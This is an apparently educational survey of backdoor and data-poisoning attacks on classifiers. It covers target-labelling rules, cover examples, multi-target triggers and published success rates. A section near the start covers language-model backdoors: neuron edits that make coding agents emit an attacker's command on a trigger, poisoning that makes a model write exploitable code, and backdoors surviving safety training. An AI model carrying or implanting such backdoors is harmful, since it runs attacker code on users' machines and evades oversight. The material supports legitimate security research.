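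Fine-tuning the teacher removed some backdoors but not others. After fine-tuning on 1% of the clean data, the frequency version still had a success rate of 99.8% in a ResNet-50 but only 3.0% in a ResNet-18. In the ResNet-50, fine-tuning almost completely removed the BadNets patch backdoor, but it also lowered that model's clean accuracy from 76.5% to 52.5%. The blended pattern still had a success rate of 99.9%.

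### From a target label to a target output

A language model has no fixed list of classes. The attacker chooses a target output instead, which is a sequence of tokens t₁, …, t_P that the model should produce after the trigger. The second term of the loss becomes

−Σ_p log μ(t_p | x, t₁, …, t_{p−1})

where μ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, given the input x and the tokens before it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares such a backdoor to a learned instruction to carry out some activity when a certain phrase appears.

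The harm depends on how the output is used. A person can ignore a strange sentence in a chat window, but an agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes, often with access to the user's files and passwords. An attacker can therefore choose a command as the target output. A short command is enough, because it can start a much longer program stored elsewhere.

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed in November 2026 that a publisher can plant such a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. Their method, Lazarus, edits neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer that have almost no effect on normal text. Each neuron adds a vector, scaled by its activation, to the vector from which the model computes its next token. The activation depends on the model's internal summary of the text so far. Lazarus sets the weights so that each neuron's activation is large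 only when the trigger and the preceding part of the target output are present, and its vector favours the next token of that output. A target output of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons.

They then refined the edited weights with a two-term loss, extended with two smaller terms. One main term rewards the target output after the trigger, and the other penalises any change from the original model's probabilities on benign text. When there is no trigger, the smaller terms penalise activity in the neurons and increases in the target output's probability.

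| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Attack success rate | Target output without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | none seen |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | none seen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | none seen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | none seen |

For Nemotron, "none seen" means no cases in 2,169 benign test sessions. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, which might matter for an agent that runs thousands of sessions. On a benchmark of 88 terminal tasks, the edited Qwen models completed 37 and the original completed 41. This difference could be chance and would be unlikely to make a user suspect a backdoor.

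Zeng and colleagues measured these success rates on recorded sessions. They gave the model the text so far, including the earlier tokens of the target output, and checked whether it predicted each next token. This is easier than acting freely as an agent. The target output also has to match the format the agent software expects. When they trained one edit to produce the same command in several formats, it succeeded 75% and 26% of the time with two agents whose formats were in the training data, and 40% of the time with a third whose format was not.

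Lazarus targets a model that someone is about to deploy, and the attacker needs write access to its weights. The publisher has this access, and an employee or an intruder may have it too. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. The edits leave traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues' detector found 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones, but they had trained it on edits of the same kind.

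Such attacks may soon require little expertise. Zeng and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code found the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines whether general-purpose language models can write a backdoor into another model's weights from plain instructions, without running that model or calculating gradients.

Further training does not reliably remove backdoors from language models. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining text also survived when the model was trained on clean data to become an assistant. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned models can each lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

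The target output can also be what the user asked for, but with a flaw in it. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). She first fine-tuned the model to use different JavaScript coding conventions, even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code with a security hole that lets outsiders run commands on the user's machine. It took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

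Ten examples is far fewer than the 750 or more that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for their command-running backdoor, but the tasks are different. Writing insecure code is close to what a coding model does anyway, whereas their backdoor had to add an unrelated command on certain dates. The news report gives no trigger or success rate, so it is unclear how often the model still wrote safe code. An attack like this is harder to notice than a misclassified traffic sign, because the program may do everything the user asked for.

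## One trigger whose target label depends on the true class

An attacker can keep the trigger and change only the target labelling function η, which maps an input's true label y to its target label. Four rules for η are common. Suppose the model has K classes, numbered 0 to K − 1.

In an all-to-one attack, η(y) = t for every y, so the trigger sends everything to the same label t. A source-specific attack redirects only one victim class s. Here η(s) = t, but η(y) = y for every other class, so the trigger should have no effect on them. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target. The usual choice is

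η(y) = (y + 1) mod K

which sends each class to the next one and the last class back to class 0. In an all-to-X attack, the attacker divides the classes into X groups and gives each group a different target. All-to-one is the case X = 1, and all-to-all is the case X = K.

The table applies these rules to the traffic-sign classifier, with stop signs as class 0, speed-limit signs as class 1 and warning signs as class 2. It shows the label the attacker wants the model to output when a sign has a yellow square on it.

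| True class | All-to-one | Source-specific | All-to-all | All-to-X (X = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |
| Speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | warning | warning |
| Warning | speed limit | warning | stop | speed limit |

The first row is the same under every rule, so someone who tested the square only on stop signs could not tell which rule the attacker used.

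Under all four rules, a given input has exactly one target label. Doan and colleagues point out that the name "all-to-all" suggests otherwise. An attacker who puts the yellow square on a stop sign can make the model answer "speed limit", but cannot choose "warning" instead at the time of the attack. Having that choice would require a different trigger for each label.

Names for these rules vary. Gu and colleagues call turning one chosen digit into another a "single target attack", which sounds like all-to-one but is source-specific. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes class-agnostic from class-specific backdoors. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) mentions only all-to-one and all-to-all, and describes all-to-all as sending a specific source class to a corresponding target.

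### Why class-dependent targets are harder to learn

In an all-to-one attack, the model can predict the target label from the trigger alone, but under the other rules it also has to recognise the true class.

The two-feature model with the score 4s + vz, where s is the content (+1 or −1) and z is the trigger bit, cannot learn an all-to-all attack, which with two classes swaps the labels. A triggered positive input scores 4 + v, which must be negative, and a triggered negative input scores −4 + v, which must be positive. No value of v can be both below −4 and above 4. At the start of training, each poisoned positive example lowers v by 0.98 times the step size and each poisoned negative example raises it by the same amount, so v stays at zero if there are equal numbers of both.

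The model needs a third feature, the product sz, which equals the content when the trigger is present and zero otherwise. With v = 0 and a weight of −8 on the product, the score is

4s − 8sz

This product is 4s without the trigger and −4s with it, so the trigger reverses the answer and benign inputs are unaffected. An image network has to compute something like this product in its inner layers by combining a trigger detector with its recognition of the content.

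Gu and colleagues picture a backdoor as separate networks, and an all-to-all attack requires a third one, which classifies digits with every label shifted by one. Their single network did all of this on handwritten digits, with an average error of 0.48% on clean digits and 0.56% on triggered ones.

If a model mistakes a triggered cat for a dog, it will probably give the dog's target label. The success of an all-to-all attack should therefore depend on how well the model recognises the classes, while an all-to-one attack has no such limit. Nguyen and Tran tested their warping trigger under both rules, with these results in per cent:

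| Dataset | All-to-one, clean accuracy | All-to-one, attack success | All-to-all, clean accuracy | All-to-all, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 93.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| CelebA (faces) | 79.0 | 99.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 |

The results on faces fit this explanation well. The model sorted faces into eight classes by make-up, smile and whether the mouth was open, and it was right only 79% of the time. The all-to-one attack still almost always worked, but the all-to-all attack succeeded about as often as the model classified clean faces correctly. On MNIST, however, all-to-all success was 3.5 points below clean accuracy, so recognising the class is not the only difficulty.

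### Success rates with more targets

In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a dataset but doesn't control training. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 white square, trained a ResNet-18 on it and averaged the results of five runs. They used the cyclic rule for ten target classes and random mappings for two, five and eight.

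At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 97.4% with one target, 89.2% with two, 87.6% with five, 87.4% with eight and 86.7% with ten. Most of the drop occurs between one target and two, when the trigger alone is no longer enough to predict the label. The model without a backdoor was 91.7% accurate, so the all-to-all attack again did slightly worse than ordinary classification.

The number of targets mattered much more when fewer examples were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, success was 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. A likely reason is that 0.2% of the training set is only 100 images. An all-to-one attack uses all 100 to train the model to predict the same label, while an all-to-all attack has only about ten images to train it on each class's target label, compared with about 250 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

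In the extended version of the paper (2025), Wang, Tian and colleagues compared how fast the model learned poisoned and clean examples. With one target, the loss on poisoned examples dropped rapidly at the start of training. This advantage faded as they added targets, and with ten targets the loss was higher on poisoned examples than on clean ones. Several defences depend on poisoned examples being easy to learn, and these worked less well against attacks with many targets.

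The type of trigger also affects the success rate. In a comparison with five target labels, patches succeeded about 90% of the time, while blended patterns stayed below 80%. Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to blended patterns covering the whole picture, which makes the true class harder to recognise.

### Which class goes to which target

With ten classes, there are 1,334,961 ways to assign each class a unique target other than itself. The cyclic rule is one of them, and it depends on the arbitrary numbering of the classes. Wang, Tian and colleagues thought some mappings would be easier to learn than others, and proposed choosing one in two steps.

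The attacker first trains a model of their own on the clean data and uses it to turn each picture into a list of features. The average of these lists over all the pictures in class i gives the position of that class, Pᵢ, and the distance between two classes is

dᵢⱼ = ‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖

A standard clustering method then sorts the classes into X groups of near neighbours, because a model should be able to treat cats and dogs as one group more easily than dogs and trucks.

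Next, the attacker gives each group C a different target η(C), chosen to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ_C Σ_{j∈C} d_{j,η(C)}

This favours targets that are far from the classes in the group. Mapping cats and dogs to "truck" should be easier to learn than mapping them to "bird", because cats and dogs share more features with birds than with trucks.

With two target labels on CIFAR-10, the method assigned cats, dogs and frogs to "truck" and the other seven classes to "dog". With ten, it swapped five pairs of classes: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with deer, birds with trucks, cats with ships, and frogs with horses. This pairs all four vehicle classes with animals and the remaining two of the six animal classes with each other.

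With five targets and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, this raised the success rate from 50.7% to 73.0%. The table shows the average gains over the cyclic or random mappings, in percentage points, across a range of poisoning rates.

| Dataset | Few targets | About half the classes | All classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (X = 2) | 9.2 (X = 5) | 5.8 (X = 10) | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 (X = 10) | 17.5 (X = 50) | 5.7 (X = 100) | 16.4 |
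| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 22.0 (X = 20) | 14.0 (X = 100) | 6.4 (X = 200) | 14.1 |

The Tiny-ImageNet gains for each number of targets exclude results at a 0.5% poisoning rate, where neither kind of mapping worked. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by less than half a percentage point.

How the classes are grouped seems to matter more than their distance to the target. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, using random groups instead of the chosen ones lowered the success rate by 23.8 points, while using random targets lowered it by only 0.8. When every class has its own target, there are no groups to choose, which explains the smaller gains in the "all classes" column. In that case, using random targets lowered the success rate by 7.1 points. Wang, Tian and colleagues also tested 200 random two-target mappings on CIFAR-10 and found that success rose with the quality of the grouping (a correlation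 of 0.51). The correlation between success and distance to the target, measured with ten targets, was 0.42 and not statistically significant.

The attacker can choose a good mapping without knowing the user's architecture or training method. When the attacker's own model differed from the user's in these respects, the success rate changed by at most 3.3 points.

The easiest mapping to learn may not be useful to the attacker. For example, an attacker who wants stop signs classified as speed limits cannot use a mapping that labels them "warning". Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest fixing the mappings the attacker needs and optimising the rest, but they did not test how much of the method's gain would remain.

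### Redirecting only one class

An attacker may want the trigger to work on one class and do nothing to the others. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a face-recognition system with a pair of glasses as the trigger. In an all-to-one attack, anyone who wears similar glasses may be identified as the target person, and a few mistakes like this could expose the backdoor. In a source-specific attack, the glasses should work only for the attacker.

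The obvious method is to poison only pictures of the victim class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tried this on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They added a box to 200 pictures from one class, about 0.5% of the training set, and relabelled those pictures with the target label. The model then gave the target label to 99.6% of triggered pictures from that class, but also to 54.6% of triggered pictures across all classes. When they pasted the box onto random images from outside the 43 classes, the rate was 98.7%.

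This happens because all the poisoned pictures fit the simpler rule "a box means the target" as well as they fit the rule "this class with a box means the target". Nothing in the training data shows which label the model should give another sign with a box.

Cover examples supply this information. They are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their true labels. With S for the poisoned pictures of the victim class, C for the cover pictures and B for the benign ones, the training loss is

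Σ_S L(f(T(x)), t) + Σ_C L(f(T(x)), y) + Σ_B L(f(x), y)

A model that responds to the trigger alone does well on the first sum but badly on the second. To do well on both, it must also respond to the class. Cover pictures, like the poisoned pictures in a clean-label attack, have the trigger and a correct label. But they come from outside the target class and teach the model to ignore the trigger.

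Tang and colleagues kept the mislabelled pictures at 2% of the training set and varied the number of cover pictures. A few cover pictures made a large difference to the number of false activations, which are triggered pictures from other classes that get the target label.

| Cover pictures, share of training set | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the victim class | 97.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
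| False activations on other classes | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 4.7% |

The first column corresponds to only about 40 cover pictures. Beyond 0.6%, adding more had almost no effect.

Even a 4.7% rate can produce many false activations because there are so many other classes. If 100 signs of each class had the trigger, the model would give the target label to 98 signs of the victim class and roughly 190 signs of the other classes, so about two thirds of the wrong answers would be unintended. This matters little to an attacker who puts a sticker on one stop sign, but a lot if the trigger is a common object.

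Cover examples can also weaken the attack. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes a face-recognition experiment with sunglasses as the trigger and 50 poisoned pictures of the victim. Adding more cover pictures reduced false activations but also made the attack succeed less often on the victim. Tang and colleagues did not see this decline, perhaps because they always used at least twice as many mislabelled pictures as cover pictures.

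Wang, Gao and colleagues reduced this conflict by varying the strength of the trigger. They put a faint square on the poisoned pictures and a solid one on the cover pictures, then used the solid square after deployment. The model thus learned to respond to even a faint trigger on the victim class and to ignore even a strong one elsewhere. These are their average results for six pairs of victim and target classes, in per cent:

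| Dataset | Same strength, attack success | Same strength, false activations | Different strengths, attack success | Different strengths, false activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2 | 5.6 | 99.1 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 13.7 | 95.3 | 1.5 |
| GTSRB | 93.4 | 15.1 | 95.9 | 2.3 |

With equal strengths, the false activation rate on traffic signs was about three times Tang and colleagues' lowest rate, although the two teams used different networks and different numbers of poisoned pictures. The attack success rate on the victim class alone would not show this difference, so evaluating a source-specific attack requires both rates.

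## Choosing among several target labels for the same input

Under each of these labelling rules, a yellow square on a stop sign produces a single label that the attacker chose before training. Some attackers may want to choose the label later. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose office doors open by face recognition. A thief who wants documents from several managers' offices has to pass as a different manager at each door.

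Doan and colleagues write this goal as

f(x) = y and f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c

The trigger function T now has two inputs, the picture x and the label c that the attacker wants. On a stop sign, T might add a yellow square for "speed limit" and a blue one for "warning". The target labelling function η is no longer needed, because the attacker chooses the target label regardless of the true class. To measure success, Doan and colleagues apply the trigger for every wrong label to every test picture and average the results. An attack that always works for half the labels and never for the others therefore scores 50%.

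In an all-to-one attack, the model only has to detect whether the trigger is present, which is one bit. A trigger that selects one of K labels has to carry log₂ K bits, which is 3.3 bits for 10 classes, 7.6 for 200, 10 for 1,000 and 12.6 for 6,000. An image can easily hold that many, since even a 4×4 patch of black and white pixels can take 65,536 forms. It is harder to train the model to respond correctly to every form with few poisoned examples and no loss of clean accuracy.

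### A separate trigger for each class

An attacker could give each of the K classes its own unrelated patch and repeat an ordinary attack K times. In the two-feature model, each patch would have its own trigger bit and weight, and a poisoned example with the "warning" patch would change only that patch's weight. So if one trigger takes 620 poisoned examples, as in the earlier calculation for a single pass through the data, 1,000 triggers take 620,000.

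Doan and colleagues built such an attack as a baseline for their own. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it succeeded 48.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The 0.3% rate amounts to complete failure, because a model that is 58% accurate and spreads its mistakes evenly over the 199 wrong labels would output each of them about 0.2% of the time without any attack. At a poisoning rate of 50%, the success rates rose to 99.0% and 95.1%, but clean accuracy fell by 5.8 and 5.2 percentage points.

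The patches in the CIFAR-10 attack probably interfered with one another, because the model had to tell each one apart from nine others. The training program cropped, rotated and flipped pictures at random, which may have made this harder. A shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the result, because the attack used 5,000 pictures (10% of the training set), or 500 for each target, whereas the all-to-one attack with a white square reached 87.8% with only 100 pictures.

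*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports a very different result for a similar baseline, which gave each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K its own grid of randomly coloured squares. The attack succeeded 0.1% of the time with two poisoned pictures per class, 2.1% with five and 100% with eight (0.62% of the training set). The model learned these grids only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to memorise individual pictures, so a user who stopped training earlier could have ended up with no backdoor.

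So separate triggers do not always have a large drawback. The size of the drawback seems to depend heavily on the design of the patches and on how long the user trains.

### Encoding the label in the strength of the trigger

One of the earliest designs, One-to-N, uses a single small square in the bottom right corner of the picture. According to Hou and colleagues, the attacker varies how strongly the square changes the pixels, and each strength selects a different target label. The attacker only needs to poison the training data. Doan and colleagues put the limit at four targets.

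Anything that alters the square can also change which target label it selects. In Hou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, One-to-N with four targets succeeded 87.4% of the time, but only 12.9% of the time after they shrank the pictures and padded them back to their original size. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, and padding can move the square.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead puts one trigger in the red values of the picture, another in the green values and a third in the blue, each with its own target label. The paper also describes a reversed version, in which the model should give a single target label only when all three triggers are present. With just one present, the success rate was still 23% to 25% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The paper counts this as an inactive backdoor, but a trigger with no effect would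 score about 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Miah, Icer and colleagues (2024), in *NoiseAttack*, add random grain to the whole picture and encode the label in its strength:

T(c, x) = x + σ_c w

The noise w has an independent random value for each pixel, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker chooses a strength σ_c for each target label. The noise pattern is new every time, so the model has to respond to the strength of the noise rather than to any particular pattern. The power of the noise is σ², so raising σ from 5 to 10 quadruples it. Miah and colleagues at one point call the power proportional to σ, but their formula gives σ².

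This attack redirects only one victim class, so its goal is narrower than f(T(c, x)) = c for every picture. The training set also contains cover examples, which are noisy pictures of the other classes with their correct labels. The attacker controls the training data and the training schedule but not the architecture or the loss function.

With two targets, t₁ and t₂, Miah and colleagues measure the average attack success rate (AASR) and the average confusion (AC):

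AASR = ½ [P(t₁ | σ₁) + P(t₂ | σ₂)]

AC = ½ [P(t₂ | σ₁) + P(t₁ | σ₂)]

Here P(t | σ) is the share of victim-class pictures with noise of strength σ that the model labels t. Suppose weak noise should make the model label aeroplanes "bird" and strong noise should make it label them "cat". A model that labels every noisy aeroplane "bird" scores 50% on both measures. A success rate of 50% can therefore mean that the attacker cannot choose the target. With N targets, a model that always gives the same target label scores 1/N.

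Miah and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with strengths of 5 for "bird" and 10 for "cat". At a poisoning rate of 10%, a VGG-16 network had an average success rate of 91.3% and a confusion (the rate at which it gave the other target label) of 2.8%. At a poisoning rate of 1% and closer strengths of 5 and 7.5, the success rate was 53.0% and the confusion was 26.6%. In that test, the model gave about 80% of the noisy aeroplanes one of the two target labels, but a third of those labels were the wrong one.

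With more targets, the noise strengths are closer together. With a ResNet-50, the average success rate was 97.2% for one target, 93.2% for two, 91.5% for three and 77.2% for four. The four-target attack used training strengths of 5, 10, 12 and 15. Similar strengths are harder to distinguish in a photograph than on a plain background, because the network has to separate the noise from the photograph's own fine detail. On a plain grey 32×32 picture, the 1,024 noise values would be enough to estimate the strength σ to within about 2%, so a program could easily distinguish 10 from 12. The attacker could space the strengths further apart, but stronger noise is easier to see. The PSNR falls from about 34 dB at σ = 5 to 25 dB at σ = 15.

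The reported rates are slightly inflated because Miah and colleagues chose the test strengths that worked best. With two targets on the ResNet-50, for example, they trained with strengths of 5 and 10 but tested with 5 and 13.

### Generating a trigger for each label

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that can make a model output any label in its dataset. In the simplest one, the trigger's position determines the label. The attacker divides the image into regions, one per class, and puts a small patch of random pixels in the region for the label they want. The pattern in the patch can be different every time. The attacker only needs to poison the training data.

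The most advanced attack by Salem and colleagues uses a neural network that takes a label and random numbers and produces a patch for that label. The attacker can place the patch at any of several positions, and different labels can share a position. They trained this network together with the classifier. Both attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time for all ten CIFAR-10 labels, with clean accuracy of 92.0%, compared with 92.4% for a model without a backdoor.

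These attacks used a lot of poisoned data. On MNIST, the generated patches needed a poisoning rate of 30% to work perfectly. The rate fell to about 10% when Salem and colleagues first trained the patch generator on CIFAR-10 and then used it only to poison the MNIST training set. In that version, the attacker doesn't need to control the classifier's training.

Doan and colleagues published *Marksman Backdoor* in 2022 and presented it as the first attack able to send an input to any class. Salem and colleagues had already done this for datasets with up to ten classes, so Marksman's real advance lies in its faint triggers and its larger number of classes. Its trigger function is

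T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), with every entry of g between −ε and ε

The generator g is a neural network that computes a new pattern for each combination of picture and label. Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.05, which is about 13 of 255 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The attacker trains the classifier on benign pictures with their true labels and on triggered pictures with randomly chosen wrong labels, while the generator learns patterns that make the classifier give those wrong labels. The generator's loss also rewards larger changes within the limit, which spreads the pattern over the whole picture. Training would converge very slowly if both networks changed at every step, so Doan and colleagues updated the classifier at every step but the generator only once per pass through the data.

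At a poisoning rate of 10%, Marksman succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, 99.7% on German traffic signs and 99.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most one percentage point. These attacks require full control of training, which a model publisher has.

A dataset publisher may be able to use Marksman too. Doan and colleagues trained a generator with one classifier, froze it, and used it to poison the training data for a new classifier. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, even when the two classifiers had different architectures. But the attacker has to add the pattern digitally to each picture before the classifier receives it, and Doan and colleagues didn't test physical versions, such as stickers on a road sign.

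### Hiding a picture of the target class

Hou and colleagues use ordinary pictures as triggers. To make a model label a frog as a truck, the attacker hides a faint greyscale picture of a truck in the picture of the frog. Each of N target classes has M such pictures, and hiding any one of them produces that label. If a defender learns to recognise one hidden truck, the attacker can switch to another.

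The attacker prepares the poisoned pictures with three networks. An embedding network combines the visible and hidden pictures. A recovery network is trained to extract the hidden picture from the result, and a discriminator is trained to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. The training penalises visible changes and errors in the recovered picture, and rewards the embedding network when the discriminator misclassifies its output. The attacker then relabels the altered pictures and publishes the dataset, but has no control over how others train models on it.

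In a test with four targets on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 11.1% of the time when Hou and colleagues trained the embedding network alone, and 99.4% when they added the recovery network. Without the recovery network, the embedding network only has to avoid visible changes and match some general features, so it can leave out most of the hidden picture. The altered pictures may then not contain enough information to identify the target label. Adding the recovery network lowered the PSNR from 49 to 44 dB, which made the changes only slightly more visible.

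On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, hidden greyscale pictures had a success rate of 94.2%, but hidden colour pictures had a success rate of only 52.7%. Hou and colleagues suggest that the colours caused the recovery network to make errors.

With five targets on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, whether each target had one hidden picture or ten. Hou and colleagues write that poisoning 2% of the training set is enough to attack several targets, but they varied the poisoning rate only in an experiment with one target, so it is unclear how well the attack works with five targets at that rate.

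### Reaching thousands of classes

Apart from the separate random grids, the attacks so far had at most 200 targets. Schneider and colleagues wanted an attack that could reach thousands of targets, with only one or two poisoned pictures for some classes, so they gave similar classes similar triggers.

Suppose that a dataset has four classes of animal, and that the trigger is two squares, each black or white. The attacker makes the first square white for animals that live in water and the second white for large animals:

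| Target label | First square | Second square |
|---|---|---|
| Whale | white | white |
| Goldfish | white | black |
| Elephant | black | white |
| Mouse | black | black |

A model can learn from poisoned examples for the other three classes to connect the first square with water and the second with size. It has also learned from clean data what whales look like, so two white squares may produce the answer "whale" even if the training set has hardly any poisoned examples with that label. If the four classes had unrelated patches, learning three of the patches would give the model no information about the fourth.

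Schneider and colleagues found such properties automatically. They took a publicly available image model as a stand-in for the user's, ran 25 pictures of each class through it, and recorded its internal features. A standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, reduced these features to the 30 numbers that best separated the classes. Let Mᵢ(c) be the average of the i-th number for class c, and M̄ᵢ its average over all classes. The i-th bit of the code for class c is then

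bᵢ(c) = 1 if Mᵢ(c) > M̄ᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The trigger is a code for the target class, drawn as 30 black or white squares in the top left corner of the picture, each 8×8 pixels. The squares cover 3.8% of a 224×224 picture, so anyone who looks closely can see them. The attacker adds the code for class c to pictures from other classes, labels them c, and publishes the dataset.

On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time with two poisoned pictures per class, 95.5% with five and 95.7% with eight. Clean accuracy was about the same as for a model without the backdoor. The separate random grids succeeded far less often with two or five pictures per class, but reached 100% with eight.

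Schneider and colleagues explain that 30 bits were too few to distinguish every class. The attacker can't assign the codes freely, because they follow from the features of each class. Two closely related classes can therefore end up with the same code, even though 30 bits can form more than a billion codes and ten bits are enough to number a thousand classes.

The attack also worked on larger parts of the full ImageNet collection. Schneider and colleagues used 12,000 poisoned pictures for each dataset, so datasets with more classes had fewer poisoned pictures per class. The last two columns give attack success rates in per cent.

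| Classes | Poisoned pictures per class | Poisoning rate | Related codes | Separate random grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| 4,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.8 | 0.03 |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.3 | 0.02 |

According to the paper's summary, the attack can control models with up to 6,000 classes at a poisoning rate of 0.15%. It succeeded less than half the time in that test, though random guessing would succeed only about 0.02% of the time.

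### How one class's trigger helps with another's

To test whether poisoning some classes helps the attack on others, Schneider and colleagues put one poisoned picture in each of 100 ImageNet-1K classes and varied the number in the other 900. As that number grew, the success rate for the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. With separate random grids, poisoning the 900 classes did not raise the success rate for the 100.

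The help could come from relatively few classes. With 4,600 poisoned pictures in total, the success rate for the 100 classes was 72.8% when the other poisoned pictures were spread over 900 other classes, and 67.7% when they were concentrated in 100 other classes.

A user inspecting a downloaded dataset might check every picture labeled "stop sign" because they worry about that class most. They would find one poisoned example, which might pass for a mistake. The examples that teach the model to respond to the code are in other classes, so the user would have to check those as well.

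Success rates also differ widely between classes, which an average doesn't show. With two poisoned pictures per class, the median class had a success rate of 98%, but at least one class had a rate of zero. An attacker who needs one particular label may therefore be nearly certain to succeed or to fail, depending on the label. The attacker could test the label beforehand by training a model on the poisoned dataset, although the user's model might behave differently.

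### Fainter triggers for a thousand classes

*IU* describes a version of this attack whose trigger is a faint noise pattern added to the picture, which is much less visible than black and white squares. Each class has a code like those of Schneider and colleagues, but with 50 bits. The attack connects two classes if their codes differ in fewer than five bits, and gives closer classes a stronger connection. A graph convolutional network, which passes information along these connections, then produces one noise pattern for each class, so related classes tend to get related patterns.

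The attacker trains this network against an honest ResNet-18 that anyone can download. For a target class c with pattern T_c, the loss is

(1 − β) max(0, p − PSNR) + β L(f_pre(x + T_c), c)

The first term penalises patterns whose PSNR is below a chosen limit p, usually 30 dB. The second term is small when the clean model f_pre assigns label c to the picture with the pattern. The attacker then adds the patterns to some training pictures, changes their labels and publishes the dataset.

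In the paper's detailed results, the success rate was 72.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.16% (two pictures per class) and reached 91.3% only at 0.62% (eight pictures per class). Another table gives 93.8% for 0.62%. The paper's summary reports success rates of up to 91.3% at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, which combines figures from two different poisoning rates.

Connections between classes raised the attack's success rate most when the patterns were faint. At a PSNR limit of 26 dB, the attack succeeded 83.9% of the time without connections and 93.1% with them. At 30 dB, the figures were 15.1% and 91.3%. Too many connections lowered the success rate, which fell to 77.6% at 30 dB when *IU* connected classes whose codes differed in up to nine bits.

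The method needs many classes to work well. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded only 23.3% of the time with 0.16% of the training data poisoned and 72.0% with 0.62%, although each class had about four times as many poisoned images as on ImageNet-1K. *IU* attributes this to the small number of classes, which leaves few related patterns to reinforce one another.

### Comparing the results

The table shows some of the main results. Each target is a label that the attacker can choose for the same input.

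| Attack | Dataset | Targets | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-N, as rebuilt by Hou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4 | not given | 87.4% |
| NoiseAttack | CIFAR-10, one victim class | 2 | 10% | 91.3% |
| Generated patches, Salem and colleagues | MNIST | 10 | 30% | 100% |
| M-to-N | CIFAR-10 | 5 | not given | 99.8% |
| Separate patches, Doan and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 10% | 0.3% |
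| Marksman | Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 10% | 99.9% |
| Separate grids, Schneider and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 0.62% | 100% |
| Related codes, Schneider and colleagues | ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% |
| Related codes, Schneider and colleagues | ImageNet-6K | 6,000 | 0.15% | 47.3% |
| *IU* | ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 0.16% | 72.0% |
| *IU* | ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 0.62% | 93.8% |

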